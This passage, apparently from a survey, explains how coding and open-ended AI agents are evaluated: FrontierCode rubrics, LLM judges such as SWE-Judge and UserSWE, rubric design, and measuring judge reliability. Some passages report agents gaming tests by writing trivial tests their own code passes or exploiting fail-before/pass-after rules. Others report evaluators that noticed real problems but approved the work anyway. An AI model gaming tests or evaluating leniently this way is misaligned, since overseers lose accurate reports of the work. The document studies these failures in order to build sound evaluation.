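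The reference patch can also be wrong. Cognition reports that its reviews often found edge cases that the projects' merged changes had missed, and one automated audit found a security vulnerability in a merged change. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the merged change, up from 60% in the first version.

### FrontierCode's tasks and rubrics

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns most of these materials into separate checks. Cognition launched it in June 2026 with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each.

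The agent gets a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, together with the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style. It has to infer other requirements from the repository, as a human contributor would. The maintainer's rubric defines which patches are acceptable.

A criterion is blocking if the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails it. Blocking criteria cover correctness, but they can also cover performance or the extent of the edit. Non-blocking criteria cover qualities such as readability and style. The score works like this:

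```
any blocking criterion fails:   score = 0
otherwise:                      score = weight of criteria passed / total weight
```

In a hypothetical rubric, correct behavior has a weight of 4, passing existing tests has 3, readable code has 2 and good comments have 1. The first two criteria are blocking, so a patch that fails either one scores 0. A patch that fails only on comments scores 90%. A patch that fails only on existing tests scores 0 instead of 70%.

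FrontierCode uses six grading methods:

| Method | What the grader does | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Adds hidden tests to the repository and runs them | Every test passes |
| Command | Runs a command, such as the project's build or style check | The command reports no error |
| Reverse-classical | Runs the agent's own tests on the original code | The tests fail |
| Adaptive classical | Has a language model fit the reference tests or the application code to the agent's solution, then runs the tests | The adapted tests pass |
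| Scope | Checks which files the agent changed and how much | The edit stays within set limits |
| Prompt | Has a language model review the diff against written instructions | The model's score reaches a threshold |

Lu and colleagues prefer tests for anything a fixed program can decide, and use a language model for qualities such as readability or a preferred design.

### Old code, scope limits and adapted tests

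The reverse-classical method checks whether the agent wrote a test that can detect the problem. For the login fix, a suitable test would be:

```python
def test_empty_password():
    assert check_password(user, "") is False
```

The original code accepts the empty password, so this test correctly fails there. If the agent had tested only a wrong password, the test would pass on the original code, so the patch would fail the criterion. Xu and Wu replayed agents' checks in the same way, but in FrontierCode the result counts toward the grade.

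But a test can fail on the old code even if it checks nothing useful. If the agent adds a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there. Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Cycle*, warn that agents can easily exploit a rule that tests must fail before the fix and pass after it. Their evaluator also reads the tests to see what they assert and which situations they cover.

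Scope checks can specify which files the agent may change or must delete, and cap the number of changed lines or files. A language model can also check that a change stays within a particular part of a file, such as one function. These limits catch unrelated rewrites, but they have to allow for other valid solutions. If the rubric for the login fix allowed changes only to the file with `check_password`, it would reject the maintainer's own solution in the login page.

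Adaptive grading addresses the problem of hidden names. A FrontierCode tool called mutagent uses a language model to make small changes to the tests or the application so that they fit together. In the Pylint task from OpenAI's audit, it could replace `get_annotation` with the name the agent chose, and then run the tests as usual. But the model might also weaken a test, for example by changing an expected value to match a wrong result. Lu and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

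### Two edits that print the same warning

One FrontierCode task shows why some criteria require reading the code. In jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings in many places, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the output channel for error messages. C++ code can also write to that channel directly with `std::cerr`.

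Some warnings are several lines long. With invented text, these are the two ways of printing them:

```cpp
// What the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it only for old files.\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for old files.\n";
```

Both versions print the same two lines in the same place, so a test that compares the output gives the same result for both. But if the project later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the maintainer's version would send the whole warning to the file, while the other would send only the first line there and still print the second on the screen. Someone would then have to find and correct every warning of this kind.

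The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so a patch with the second version scores 0 even though its current behavior is correct. A less strict maintainer might merge the patch and ask for a correction later, but the request said to use the new function for every warning, and the second line is part of a warning. An evaluator with only the test results would have no reason to object. One that saw the diff and the request could notice the problem, but it would need the maintainer's rubric to know that the problem should block the merge.

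### Cognition's claim of 81% fewer errors

Before using a rubric, the task's author writes a wrong or incomplete solution and tries to get it accepted. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Devin looks for further ways to cheat. The author then writes four solutions of different quality, whose scores should be spread between 0% and 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result, and researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves.

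Lu and colleagues claim, based on their own analysis of agents' runs, that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer misclassifications than SWE-Bench Pro. They describe the figure inconsistently, in one place as a reduction in false positives (bad patches that pass) and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications compared with "other leading benchmarks".

A relative figure also doesn't show how many errors remain. If SWE-Bench Pro misclassified 30% of patches, an 81% reduction would leave about 6%, while a starting rate of 10% would leave about 2%. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes it hard for anyone else to repeat the analysis. The benchmark's careful construction makes a substantial improvement plausible, but the only evidence for its size is Cognition's own report. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, because it ranks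 its own models on the benchmark, as in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

### FrontierCode scores since launch

At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores: 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest (Main) and 13.4% on the 50 hardest (Diamond). GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. These are average rubric scores, not shares of tasks solved. Each model had five attempts per task at every level of reasoning effort, and Lu and colleagues reported its score at the level with the best average.

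According to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, version 1.1 reports scores for only two of these sets, Main and the full 150 tasks. Runs may use the internet normally, but those flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution score 0.

Version 2.0 followed in October 2026, with 43% more blocking criteria and larger edits. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Cognition published these scores for both versions:

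| Model | Version 1.1 (Main) | Version 2.0 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

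The eight models are within 11 percentage points of each other on version 1.1 but spread over 28 points on version 2.0. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, drops from third place to sixth, which is some evidence that the company did not tailor the new version to its model.

### Predicting test results without running the code

FrontierCode needs a working copy of each project to run its tests. Setting one up can take a lot of work, and for some company code it may be impossible. *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could predict test results by reading the code.

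The judge, Claude 3 Opus, receives one hidden test and the agent's diff, extended to show each changed function in full. It predicts whether the test will pass and gives its confidence from 0 to 100. If its confidence is 65 or lower, the prediction counts as a failure unless the test is very short. The judge repeats this for each new test in the human fix, and the patch passes only if every test is predicted to pass.

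The judge predicted individual test results with an accuracy of 84.8% and an F1 of 91.6% on patches that one coding agent wrote for 300 SWE-bench tasks. A program that always answered "pass" would have done about as well, with an accuracy of about 85% and an F1 of about 92%, because about 85% of the tests passed. The judge recognized only about 10% of the failing tests.

For whole patches, its accuracy was 71.4% and its F1 was 82.1%. Yadavally and colleagues compared this with judges that had other material to go on. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall:

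| Material besides the diff | F1 | F1 if every patch passed | Bad patches that the judge passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue | 47.0 | 48 | 90% |
| The reference patch | 59.1 | 48 | 42% |
| All hidden tests at once | 48.8 | 48 | 94% |
| Hidden tests, one at a time | 82.1 | 82 | 82% |

Yadavally and colleagues conclude that hidden tests are more useful to a judge than the reference patch, but their published figures don't support this. The figures imply that about 69% of the patches were good in the last row and only about 31% in the others, so the F1 scores are not comparable. Only the judge with the reference patch did clearly better than approving every patch would. The researchers' possible explanation, that a valid fix can look very different from the human one, is still reasonable.

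In the first row, the judge saw only the issue and the diff and accepted nearly every bad patch, which shows the risk of giving a judge too little information. The judge was Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024. A current model would probably find more of the faults, but it would still have to work out the program's behavior without observing it.

The predictions were somewhat more useful for ranking. When Yadavally and colleagues ordered four agents' patches for the same task by the share of tests the judge expected each to pass, the order matched the true one exactly in about 68% of tasks.

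### SWE-Judge: reading the edit and running it

SWE-Judge, the evaluator agent in the SWE-Cycle benchmark, can both read and run code. The benchmark has 489 tasks from three earlier collections, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The agent being evaluated either handles one stage (installing the project's software, fixing the code or writing tests) or does all three in a single run. SWE-Judge uses Claude Opus 4.5 and works in that agent's container, so it has the files and software the agent left there.

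To judge a fix, SWE-Judge first reads the issue and the reference patch and lists the cause of the bug, the expected behavior and the important edge cases. It reviews the agent's code against this list. It then runs the code and reads the raw output, because a script that extracts the results can extract them incorrectly. SWE-Judge gives one score for reading and one for running, each 0, 1 or 2. A fix that runs correctly but doesn't handle an edge case might get 1 for reading and 2 for running, for a total of 75%. A task counts as solved only if both scores are 2.

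Guan and colleagues found that SWE-Judge matched human labels on 95.6% of 113 code fixes and on 96.9% of 489 runs that covered all three stages. They also collected 93 code fixes on which SWE-Judge and the usual test scripts disagreed. People sided with SWE-Judge on 94.6%, with the script on 2.2%, and with neither on the rest. Across all three stages, 36.0% of the scripts' mistakes came from excessive strictness, 32.8% from breakdowns in the grading software, and 27.0% from excessive leniency. These results strongly favor SWE-Judge, but a sample of disagreements can't include patches that both methods wrongly accepted.

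When Guan and colleagues removed the reference patches, SWE-Judge's scores for reading rose by 18.4 percentage points. They interpret the rise as inflation because the evaluator overlooked faults when it had no known solution. Part of the rise could also come from valid alternatives that the evaluator had marked down because they looked different from the reference. The high agreement with people suggests that most of the rise came from leniency, but an average score can't show how much each cause contributed.

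In the runs that covered all three stages, SWE-Judge examined the diff and the reference patch in every evaluation but ran tests in only 45.7%. In 36.1%, it checked whether the project could be built, and in 34.6% it wrote its own test scripts. In 4.8%, it added faults to the code to see whether the agent's tests would detect them.

The scores also depend heavily on whose tests the evaluator runs. When agents only had to fix the code, SWE-Judge had the official tests, and all six models scored lower for running than for reading. In the three-stage runs, it used the agent's own tests, improving them with the help of the official ones if it judged them to be poor. All six models then scored higher for running than for reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 57% for running and 68% for reading in the first setting, but 90% and 61% in the second. Guan and colleagues attribute the higher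 running scores partly to agents repeatedly testing and correcting their code. But they also found that agents often wrote trivial tests that their own code would pass, so easier tests probably account for some of the increase.

### UserSWE: test results first, judgment second

UserSWE gives language models less freedom to decide whether a fix works. Its 72 tasks are conversations in which a simulated user reports a bug and responds to the agent's attempts. The software runs the project's tests after every turn, and a model called the Judge then receives:

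- the user's latest message, some earlier ones and the agent's response;
- the test results;
- fingerprints of the workspace, which show whether the agent's files have changed;
- records of what the agent looked up online and whether it tried to open protected files;
- the number of turns left and any earlier ruling on a rewritten test.

The Judge returns a verdict on each requirement, the evidence for it, the next message from the user and an overall status, such as "continue" or "done". If the Judge reports that the agent only talked and changed nothing, but the fingerprint has changed, the software rejects that status and asks the Judge again. A fingerprint doesn't show what changed or whether the change was good.

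A second model, the Reviewer, checks the Judge's decision before it takes effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fill the two roles and swap them between tasks. The Reviewer rewrote 40.9% of the decisions overall, 62.4% when it was GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.4% when it was Claude Opus 5. Many of the objections concerned the simulated user's next message, so these figures are not error rates for verdicts. Wu and colleagues also count only disagreements between the two models and don't compare their verdicts with human ones. The project's tests serve as the ground truth, so there is no separate agreement rate like the one for SWE-Judge.

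The models can overrule a failed test, but only by rewriting it and running the new version. In one task, the agent had to convert a battery's voltage to a percentage, and it chose a different function name from the human developer. In simplified form, the two tests were:

```python
# The project's test: fails because the function has another name
assert estimate_battery_level_percentage(3811) == 50

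# The rewritten test: passes
assert voltage_to_percent(3811) == 50
```

The rewritten test kept all 22 of the original pairs of voltages and percentages. A rewritten test counts only if it meets these conditions:

1. It passes on the agent's code, and the tests for existing features still pass.
2. It fails on the original code.
3. The Reviewer agrees that it still checks the behavior that the issue requires.

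The Judge requested at least one rewrite in 14.6% of the combinations of agent and task, and 51.2% of the requests succeeded. Of the 62 that did not, 47 failed the first condition, 6 the second and 9 the third. In those last nine cases, a purely automatic check would have accepted the new test because it ran exactly as required, even though it had dropped part of what the user needed.

These rules protect good patches from tests that are too narrow, but they do little about tests that check too little. If a test passes, the Judge can't mark that requirement as failed. In the login fix, the existing tests pass, so even a Judge that detected the locked-out users couldn't reject the patch on the tested requirements. SWE-Judge could give the same patch a lower score based on reading the code, if it looked at the invitation page. FrontierCode could reject the patch, but only if the maintainer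 had included invited users in the tests or the rubric.

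## Instructions and workflows for judging open-ended tasks

A test can check the behavior that a bug fix changes, but many requests are less definite. Suppose a bakery owner sends an agent a list of opening hours and prices and writes, "Build a small website for my bakery. Show our hours and prices, let people order a cake, and make it feel warm and handmade." Many different websites would satisfy the owner, so there is no reference solution to compare the result with. Whether a page feels warm is also partly a matter of taste. Open-ended tasks like this one are common in professional work such as market analysis, where there is rarely a single correct answer, according to *JADE* (2026), a framework for evaluating such work.

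"Did the agent succeed?" is a poor instruction for these tasks because it leaves the evaluator to decide what success means. One evaluator might pass an attractive site with a broken order form, and another might fail a good site over one wrong price. Human evaluators have the same problem. The three experts who graded coding agents for Zhuge and colleagues had a list of requirements for each project but few instructions on how to apply them, and any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the verdicts. When they later wrote down the rules they had followed, the rules differed. For example, one expert had required the code to work when run, where possible, and another had only read it.

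### Turning a request into criteria

A criterion turns one part of the request into a question that an evaluator can answer, even when that part is a matter of taste. In a March 2026 account of how it gets Claude to build web pages and applications, Anthropic notes that "Is this design beautiful?" is hard to answer consistently, while asking whether a design follows stated principles gives the model something concrete to grade. To meet Anthropic's originality criterion, a design must show signs of deliberate choices. A design with purple gradients over white cards, for example, fails.

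A usable criterion also specifies the evidence, where to find it, and what to answer if it is missing. Here is an invented rubric for the bakery website:

| Criterion | Points | Evidence and where to find it | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening hours are correct | 2 | The hours on the site, compared with the owner's list | Not met, once the evaluator has opened every page |
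| Every product has the right price | 3 | The prices on the site, compared with the owner's list | Not met, once the evaluator has opened every page |
| The bakery receives cake orders | 4 | Send an order through the form, then look for it in the database | Cannot decide, if the evaluator has no access to the database |
| The site works on a phone | 2 | Use the site in a browser at phone width | Cannot decide, if the browser can't change its width |
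| The design looks made for this bakery | 4 | Particular choices of color, lettering and images, visible in screenshots | Cannot decide, if there are no screenshots |
| The site uses the owner's photos | 1 | The images on the site, compared with the photos the owner sent | Does not apply, if the owner sent none |

The last column separates three situations. If the evaluator looked everywhere and found no opening hours, the agent left them out. If the evaluator couldn't open the database, it can't determine whether the form works. If the owner sent no photos, there is nothing to judge.

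Rosset and colleagues describe several problems with rubrics written by language models. The model may add requirements that the user never stated, such as a newsletter sign-up, and the agent then loses points for following the request. Criteria may overlap, so that the agent loses points several times for one mistake. If the bakery rubric had separate criteria for "the form accepts an order" and "the bakery receives the order", a form that doesn't work at all would fail both. A model that writes and scores the rubric in one step also tends to invent criteria that fit what the agent did, so their system writes the rubric before it is given the run. Side effects are hard to predict at that stage, so a separate check looks for them afterward.

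### Scoring the bakery website

Suppose the hours and prices are correct and the site works on a phone. The design earns 2 of its 4 points. The order form shows "Thank you" but stores nothing, and the owner sent no photos. Rosset and colleagues divide the points earned by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply:

```
(2 + 3 + 0 + 2 + 2) / (2 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 4) = 9 / 15 = 60%
```

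If the rubric had counted the missing photos as a failure, the score would be 9/16, or 56%.

Now suppose the evaluator can't open the database, so it can't detect that the form is broken. Leaving out the criterion for orders would raise the site's score from 60% to 82% (9/11) just because the evaluator couldn't check that criterion. It is safer to report a range, from 60% if the form fails to 87% if it works.

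A score of 60% also doesn't show that customers can't order a cake, which was one of the few things the owner asked for. FrontierCode's blocking criteria would reduce the score to zero. Rosset and colleagues instead report two results. A process score measures how well the agent worked, without penalizing it for obstacles outside its control, such as an out-of-stock product. A separate yes-or-no outcome records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and for the bakery it is "no".

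Real rubrics can be much longer. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 investment-banking tasks with 67 to 128 criteria each. Two bankers independently judged all 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them. About a fifth of the criteria required the evaluator to recalculate a figure from its inputs, and about a sixth were about visual presentation.

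### A fixed sequence or a changing plan

The rubric specifies what to check but not how to check it. You et al. distinguish evaluators that follow prescribed steps, evaluators that write a plan for each task before they start, and evaluators that revise their plan as they learn more.

For the bakery, a fixed sequence might open the home page, click the "Order" button, fill in the form and look for the order in a table called `orders`. Every website gets the same checks, so scores are comparable and costs are predictable. But like the fixed script for Cognition's dashboard, the sequence can reject working software, for example if the agent named the table `cake_requests`. An evaluator that can change its plan could look for the right table. It might also examine one site more thoroughly than another, or stop as soon as a page looks convincing, so two evaluations of the same site may differ.

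An early mistake can affect every later check. Suppose the agent left an old draft in the project folder next to the finished site, and the evaluator opens the draft. It then checks the prices, form and design of the wrong version. Its verdicts are consistent with each other, so nothing looks wrong. An evaluator that follows a fixed sequence never rechecks which version it opened, while one that revises its plan can, but only if something makes it doubt its choice.

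Dücker and colleagues compared Gandalf, an evaluator that chooses its own checks, with three others. Zhuge and colleagues' evaluator follows set steps to find and read files, another reads only the trajectory, and the third reads text extracted from the files that the agent changed. They measured F1 for detecting unmet criteria. On the banking tasks, Gandalf scored 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.852 for the strongest alternative, and cost a fifth as much. On a set of personal-assistant tasks, Gandalf scored 0.955 and the best alternative scored 0.934.

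These gains in accuracy are small, and the ability to choose checks may not explain them, because Gandalf could also run code in the agent's environment and its prompt included guidance on the conventions of the field. Judging many criteria in one session saves money because Gandalf doesn't have to reopen files, but a mistake about a file could then carry over from one criterion to the next.

JADE combines the two approaches. It uses fixed, expert-written procedures to keep its evaluations stable, and adds checks for the particular claims in each answer. The evaluator in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) looks for more evidence when the outcome is unclear. For each criterion, it must report its evidence, its uncertainty and the operations it performed. With such a report, the bakery's owner could see that the evaluator had opened the old draft.

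An evaluator that revises its plan also needs a rule for when to stop. It might stop when the evidence seems sufficient, or when further checks no longer change the verdict. You et al. point out that neither condition shows that the evaluator's confidence is justified.

### DevAI and its linked requirements

Zhuge and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, introduced the term "Agent-as-a-Judge" along with a benchmark called DevAI. Its 55 tasks are small AI projects with 365 requirements in total. Another 125 optional preferences cover vaguer wishes, such as a "user-friendly" interface. Many requirements depend on others. In one task, the agent builds a program that recognizes emotions in speech:

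```
R0  load the recordings            depends on nothing
R1  clean up the sound             depends on R0
R2  extract the sound features     depends on R0, R1
R3  build the model                depends on nothing
R4  save the model's accuracy      depends on R2, R3
```

When the score takes prerequisites into account, failing R0 means also failing R1, R2 and R4. By the experts' consensus, the agent GPT-Pilot met 44.8% of the requirements when each one counted separately, but only 29.0% when its prerequisites also had to be met. The second score is closer to what a user could use. But it magnifies the evaluator's mistakes, because an agent whose R0 was wrongly rejected would lose credit for four requirements. Zhuge and colleagues report both scores, which makes this effect visible.

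Their evaluator handles each requirement with five modules:

1. Graph maps the project's files and how they depend on each other.
2. Locate picks up to five files that the requirement refers to.
3. Read opens them, including images and documents.
4. Retrieve finds relevant passages in the trajectory.
5. Ask gives the verdict, "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", with a short reason.

The evaluator has no "cannot decide" option, and none of its modules runs the program. If Locate picks the wrong file, Ask bases its verdict on the wrong evidence.

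The researchers compared this evaluator with an ordinary judge on the work of three agents. The table shows how often the evaluator and the judge each agreed with the experts' consensus. The last row is calculated from the share of requirements that the experts rejected.

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, without the trajectory | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Judge, with the trajectory | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
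| Evaluator agent, without the trajectory | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Evaluator agent, with the trajectory | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Single expert, on average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Always answering "unsatisfied" | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |

The evaluator agent did about as well as a single expert and clearly better than the judge. Without the trajectory, the judge was barely more accurate on OpenHands than a program that rejects every requirement, because it accepted only 11.5% of the requirements while the experts accepted 42.9%. The experts were authors of the paper, so their consensus is not an independent standard.

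The evaluator agent's better verdicts took longer to produce but cost little more. It evaluated the whole benchmark in about two hours for $30.58, while the judge took 11 minutes and cost $29.63. Zhuge and colleagues put the cost of the experts' 86.5 hours at $1,297.50, assuming $15 an hour, which is low for specialists.

They also measured the effect of individual modules on the OpenHands results:

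| Modules | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ask only | 65.0% |
| Graph added | 76.0% |
| Read added | 82.2% |
| Locate added | 90.4% |
| Search added, then removed | 86.1% |
| Retrieve added | 90.2% |
| Planning added | 88.5% |
| Memory added | 88.0% |

Finding and opening the right files produced nearly all of the improvement. Search, which looks for relevant pieces of code, lowered agreement, probably because the projects were so small that the evaluator had little need for it. Planning let the evaluator choose its next actions, and Memory gave it its earlier verdicts. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that once the evaluator had accepted one requirement, Memory made it too willing to accept those that followed. That would be another case of an early mistake affecting later checks, but the evidence is weak. Agreement fell by about six of 365 verdicts after Planning was added, and by only two more after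 Memory was added. The experiment also used 2024 models, so it is weak evidence of how well current models can plan an evaluation.

### AgencyBench: one judge for the code and one for the pictures

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides the judging between two models. The benchmark has 138 tasks grouped into 32 scenarios, which take about 90 tool calls each on average. In one scenario, an agent builds the board game Gomoku in five stages. After each stage, a script opens the game, clicks on the board, and saves screenshots and recordings. Claude 4 Sonnet then judges the code and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges the images. Each gives a score from 0 to 10, and the final score is their average.

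Written bands explain what the scores mean. For the images, they are roughly:

| Score | What the images show |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing relevant, or a broken program |
| 3–5 | The page loads, but key interactions are missing or the design is clearly wrong |
| 6–7 | The main elements work, but some details are missing |
| 8–9 | Clear evidence for almost every criterion |
| 10 | An exact match with every requirement |

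The image judge must mark any feature it can't see as "Not Demonstrated". This keeps it from counting an unseen feature as working, but the label doesn't distinguish a missing button from a missing screenshot.

Four experts scored 50 tasks with the same rubrics. Their scores matched the judges' with a kappa of 0.93, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This single figure doesn't show how closely each judge agreed with the experts.

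Like a weighted sum, the average can hide a serious fault. A task passes at 60%, so an 8 for the code makes up for a 4 for the images.

The Gomoku scenario also shows two ways an early error can spread. The script clicks at the coordinates that the agent's own code reports for the board. If those coordinates are wrong, the clicks miss, and a game that works for a person fails the checks. Later rubrics also repeat earlier requirements. The board must be 640 pixels wide, give or take 4, in all five stages, so a 650-pixel board can lose points five times. However, another model lists the failed criteria, and the agent can try again to correct them.

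### OSWorld-Pro: judging progress step by step

*OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, applies criteria to every step of a run. Its 305 computer tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. For each step, the judge answers four questions:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
2. Is that subgoal possible in this environment?
3. Did the step make progress toward it?
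4. Did the step complete it?

For example, if the subgoal is to add a slide at the end of a presentation, clicking "New Slide" makes progress, and the subgoal is complete as soon as the slide appears. An agent that completes eight subgoals and fails the ninth gets credit for the eight, but it might get none if the evaluator checked only the final file.

Human annotators spent more than 5,000 hours producing 67,264 labels. The table compares them with a second person who labeled the same runs independently and with the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort:

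| | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal the step aims at | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Subgoal is possible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Step completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Subgoals with the correct final status | 95.6% | 94.1% |

The first four rows are macro-F1 scores. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

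The judge was nearly as reliable as a person at recognizing finished subgoals but much worse at recognizing impossible ones. It labeled the subgoal impossible in 5.1% of steps, while the annotators did so in 15.3%. Reasoning widened the gap, since the same model with reasoning turned off gave that label in 9.7% of steps. A developer who used these labels to find out why agents fail would too often blame the agent for failures caused by the environment.

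The four answers depend on each other. If a subgoal is impossible, the rules require "no" for both progress and completion. The scores in the table leave out most of the effect of this dependence, because each answer counts only if the judge got the previous one right. Under another rule, a step can aim only at the same subgoal as the step before it or at the next one. This fits tasks with a strict order, but if the judge moves on to the next subgoal too early, it can't go back.

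Judging all the runs once with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $250. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, cost about $15 and got the final status right for 91.2% of the subgoals.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic describes a system of three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator helps decide what to check and then tries out the application. The planner leaves out technical details because a mistake in them would carry over into everything the generator builds.

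In the original version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before writing any code, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. For the level editor in a program for making video games, they settled on 27 criteria. As Rosset and colleagues recommend, they set the criteria before there was a result, so the criteria could not be tailored to it. But the generator might propose tests that it is likely to pass, so the value of the criteria depends heavily on how critically the evaluator reviews them.

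The evaluator then used Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser, to click through the running application as a user would, and it also tested the database. It scored the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below its minimum, the generator had to try again. These minimums work much like FrontierCode's blocking criteria.

For web pages, Anthropic gave more weight to overall design quality and originality than to technical execution and ease of use. Claude already did well on the last two, so Anthropic chose the weights to push it to improve on the first two. Someone deciding whether to accept a finished site would need different weights. The bakery's owner, for example, probably cares more about the order form than about originality. The wording of the criteria also affected the results, because both agents read them. The phrase "the best designs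 are museum quality" made the designs look more alike.

In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Its testing was also superficial. The developer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed the prompt, repeating this for several rounds until the grading seemed reasonable. This process brings the evaluator closer to the developer's judgment, which may differ from the user's.

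Anthropic gives examples as evidence, not measurements. When a single agent built the game-making program, the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost, but the planner had also written a much more detailed specification, so the evaluator's contribution is unclear. Its effect is easier to see in a later run, in which the agents built a music program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator reported that users couldn't drag audio clips and that the record button didn't record.

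The evaluator is not always worth its cost. After Anthropic switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the generator could do more tasks reliably by itself. The evaluator only added expense on those tasks.

### When the evaluator and the agent share a blind spot

In Anthropic's system, the generator and the evaluator are both Claude. If Claude tends to mistake generic pages for original ones, both agents may make the same mistake, and a detailed rubric won't necessarily expose it. When testing the music program, the evaluator could find that the record button did nothing, but it couldn't judge whether a song sounded good because Claude can't hear.

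Anthropic replies that making a separate evaluator skeptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work. Skepticism helps with overconfidence, but it doesn't supply abilities or knowledge that both agents lack. Anthropic also acknowledges that a separate evaluator still tends to be generous toward language models' work.

Another possible remedy is to use a judge from a different developer, as AgencyBench does for images. OSWorld-Pro uses a GPT-5.6 model to judge agents, including GPT-5.6 agents. Its developers are reassured that the judge ranked four Claude models above itself by share of tasks completed. But by share of possible subgoals completed, it ranked the three GPT-5.6 models first, with about 93% each, compared with 86% to 91% for the Claude models. Without human labels for those runs, neither ranking shows whether the judge favors its own model family.

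A more convincing reply is to give the evaluator evidence and knowledge that don't come from the model. The evaluator can check whether the database contains the cake order, whatever the two agents believe about the form. Written guidance can supply the conventions of a field, as it does for accounting in Dücker and colleagues' work. For "warm and handmade", the owner could score a few example pages for the evaluator to learn from. Anthropic similarly used examples with detailed scores to bring its evaluator's judgments closer to the developer's.

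## Measuring how far the evaluator can be trusted

Anthropic adjusted its evaluator until one developer found the grading reasonable, but that doesn't show how often the evaluator is wrong. To find out, a developer has to test it on runs of known quality, such as those that experts have labeled or that contain planted faults like the ones at Mohammadi's refund desk.

*BabelJudge* (2026) describes a test for judges that compare two runs. The test takes the record of a correct run and damages a copy in one of nine ways, for example by adding a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The judge then picks the better of the two. One kind of damage only adds unnecessary steps, which shows whether the judge prefers longer records.

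The label on a planted fault is certain to be correct, but real faults may look different from planted ones, as they did at the refund desk, so it is worth testing the evaluator on both.

A correct verdict can also rest on a bad reason. Suppose an evaluator fails the bakery website for showing a wrong price. The price is right, but the order form is broken, so the verdict matches the label by luck. People can catch such cases by reviewing the evidence the evaluator cites, as they do at Cognition.

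### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label runs at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

In the invented example of 100 coding runs from the first section, 60 runs were good and the evaluator passed 72. It agreed with the labels on 76. If it had handed out its 72 passes at random, it would have agreed on about 54:

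```
chance agreement = 0.72 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.40 ≈ 0.54
kappa            = (0.76 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.47
```

An evaluator that passed every run would agree with 60% of the labels and have a kappa of 0.

The rate at which experts agree with each other is a realistic target for a judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reanalyzed the web-browsing runs from AgentRewardBench, including 84 that two experts had labeled. The experts agreed on 89.3% of those, with a kappa of 0.78. A judge that agrees with one expert about 90% of the time is doing about as well as a second expert would, and these labels can't show whether it is any better.

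### Mistakes in the labels

People overlook things, and some cases have no clear answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and each question had answers from 100 people. On some questions everyone agreed, and on others the votes split almost evenly among three answers, a difference that a single majority label doesn't show.

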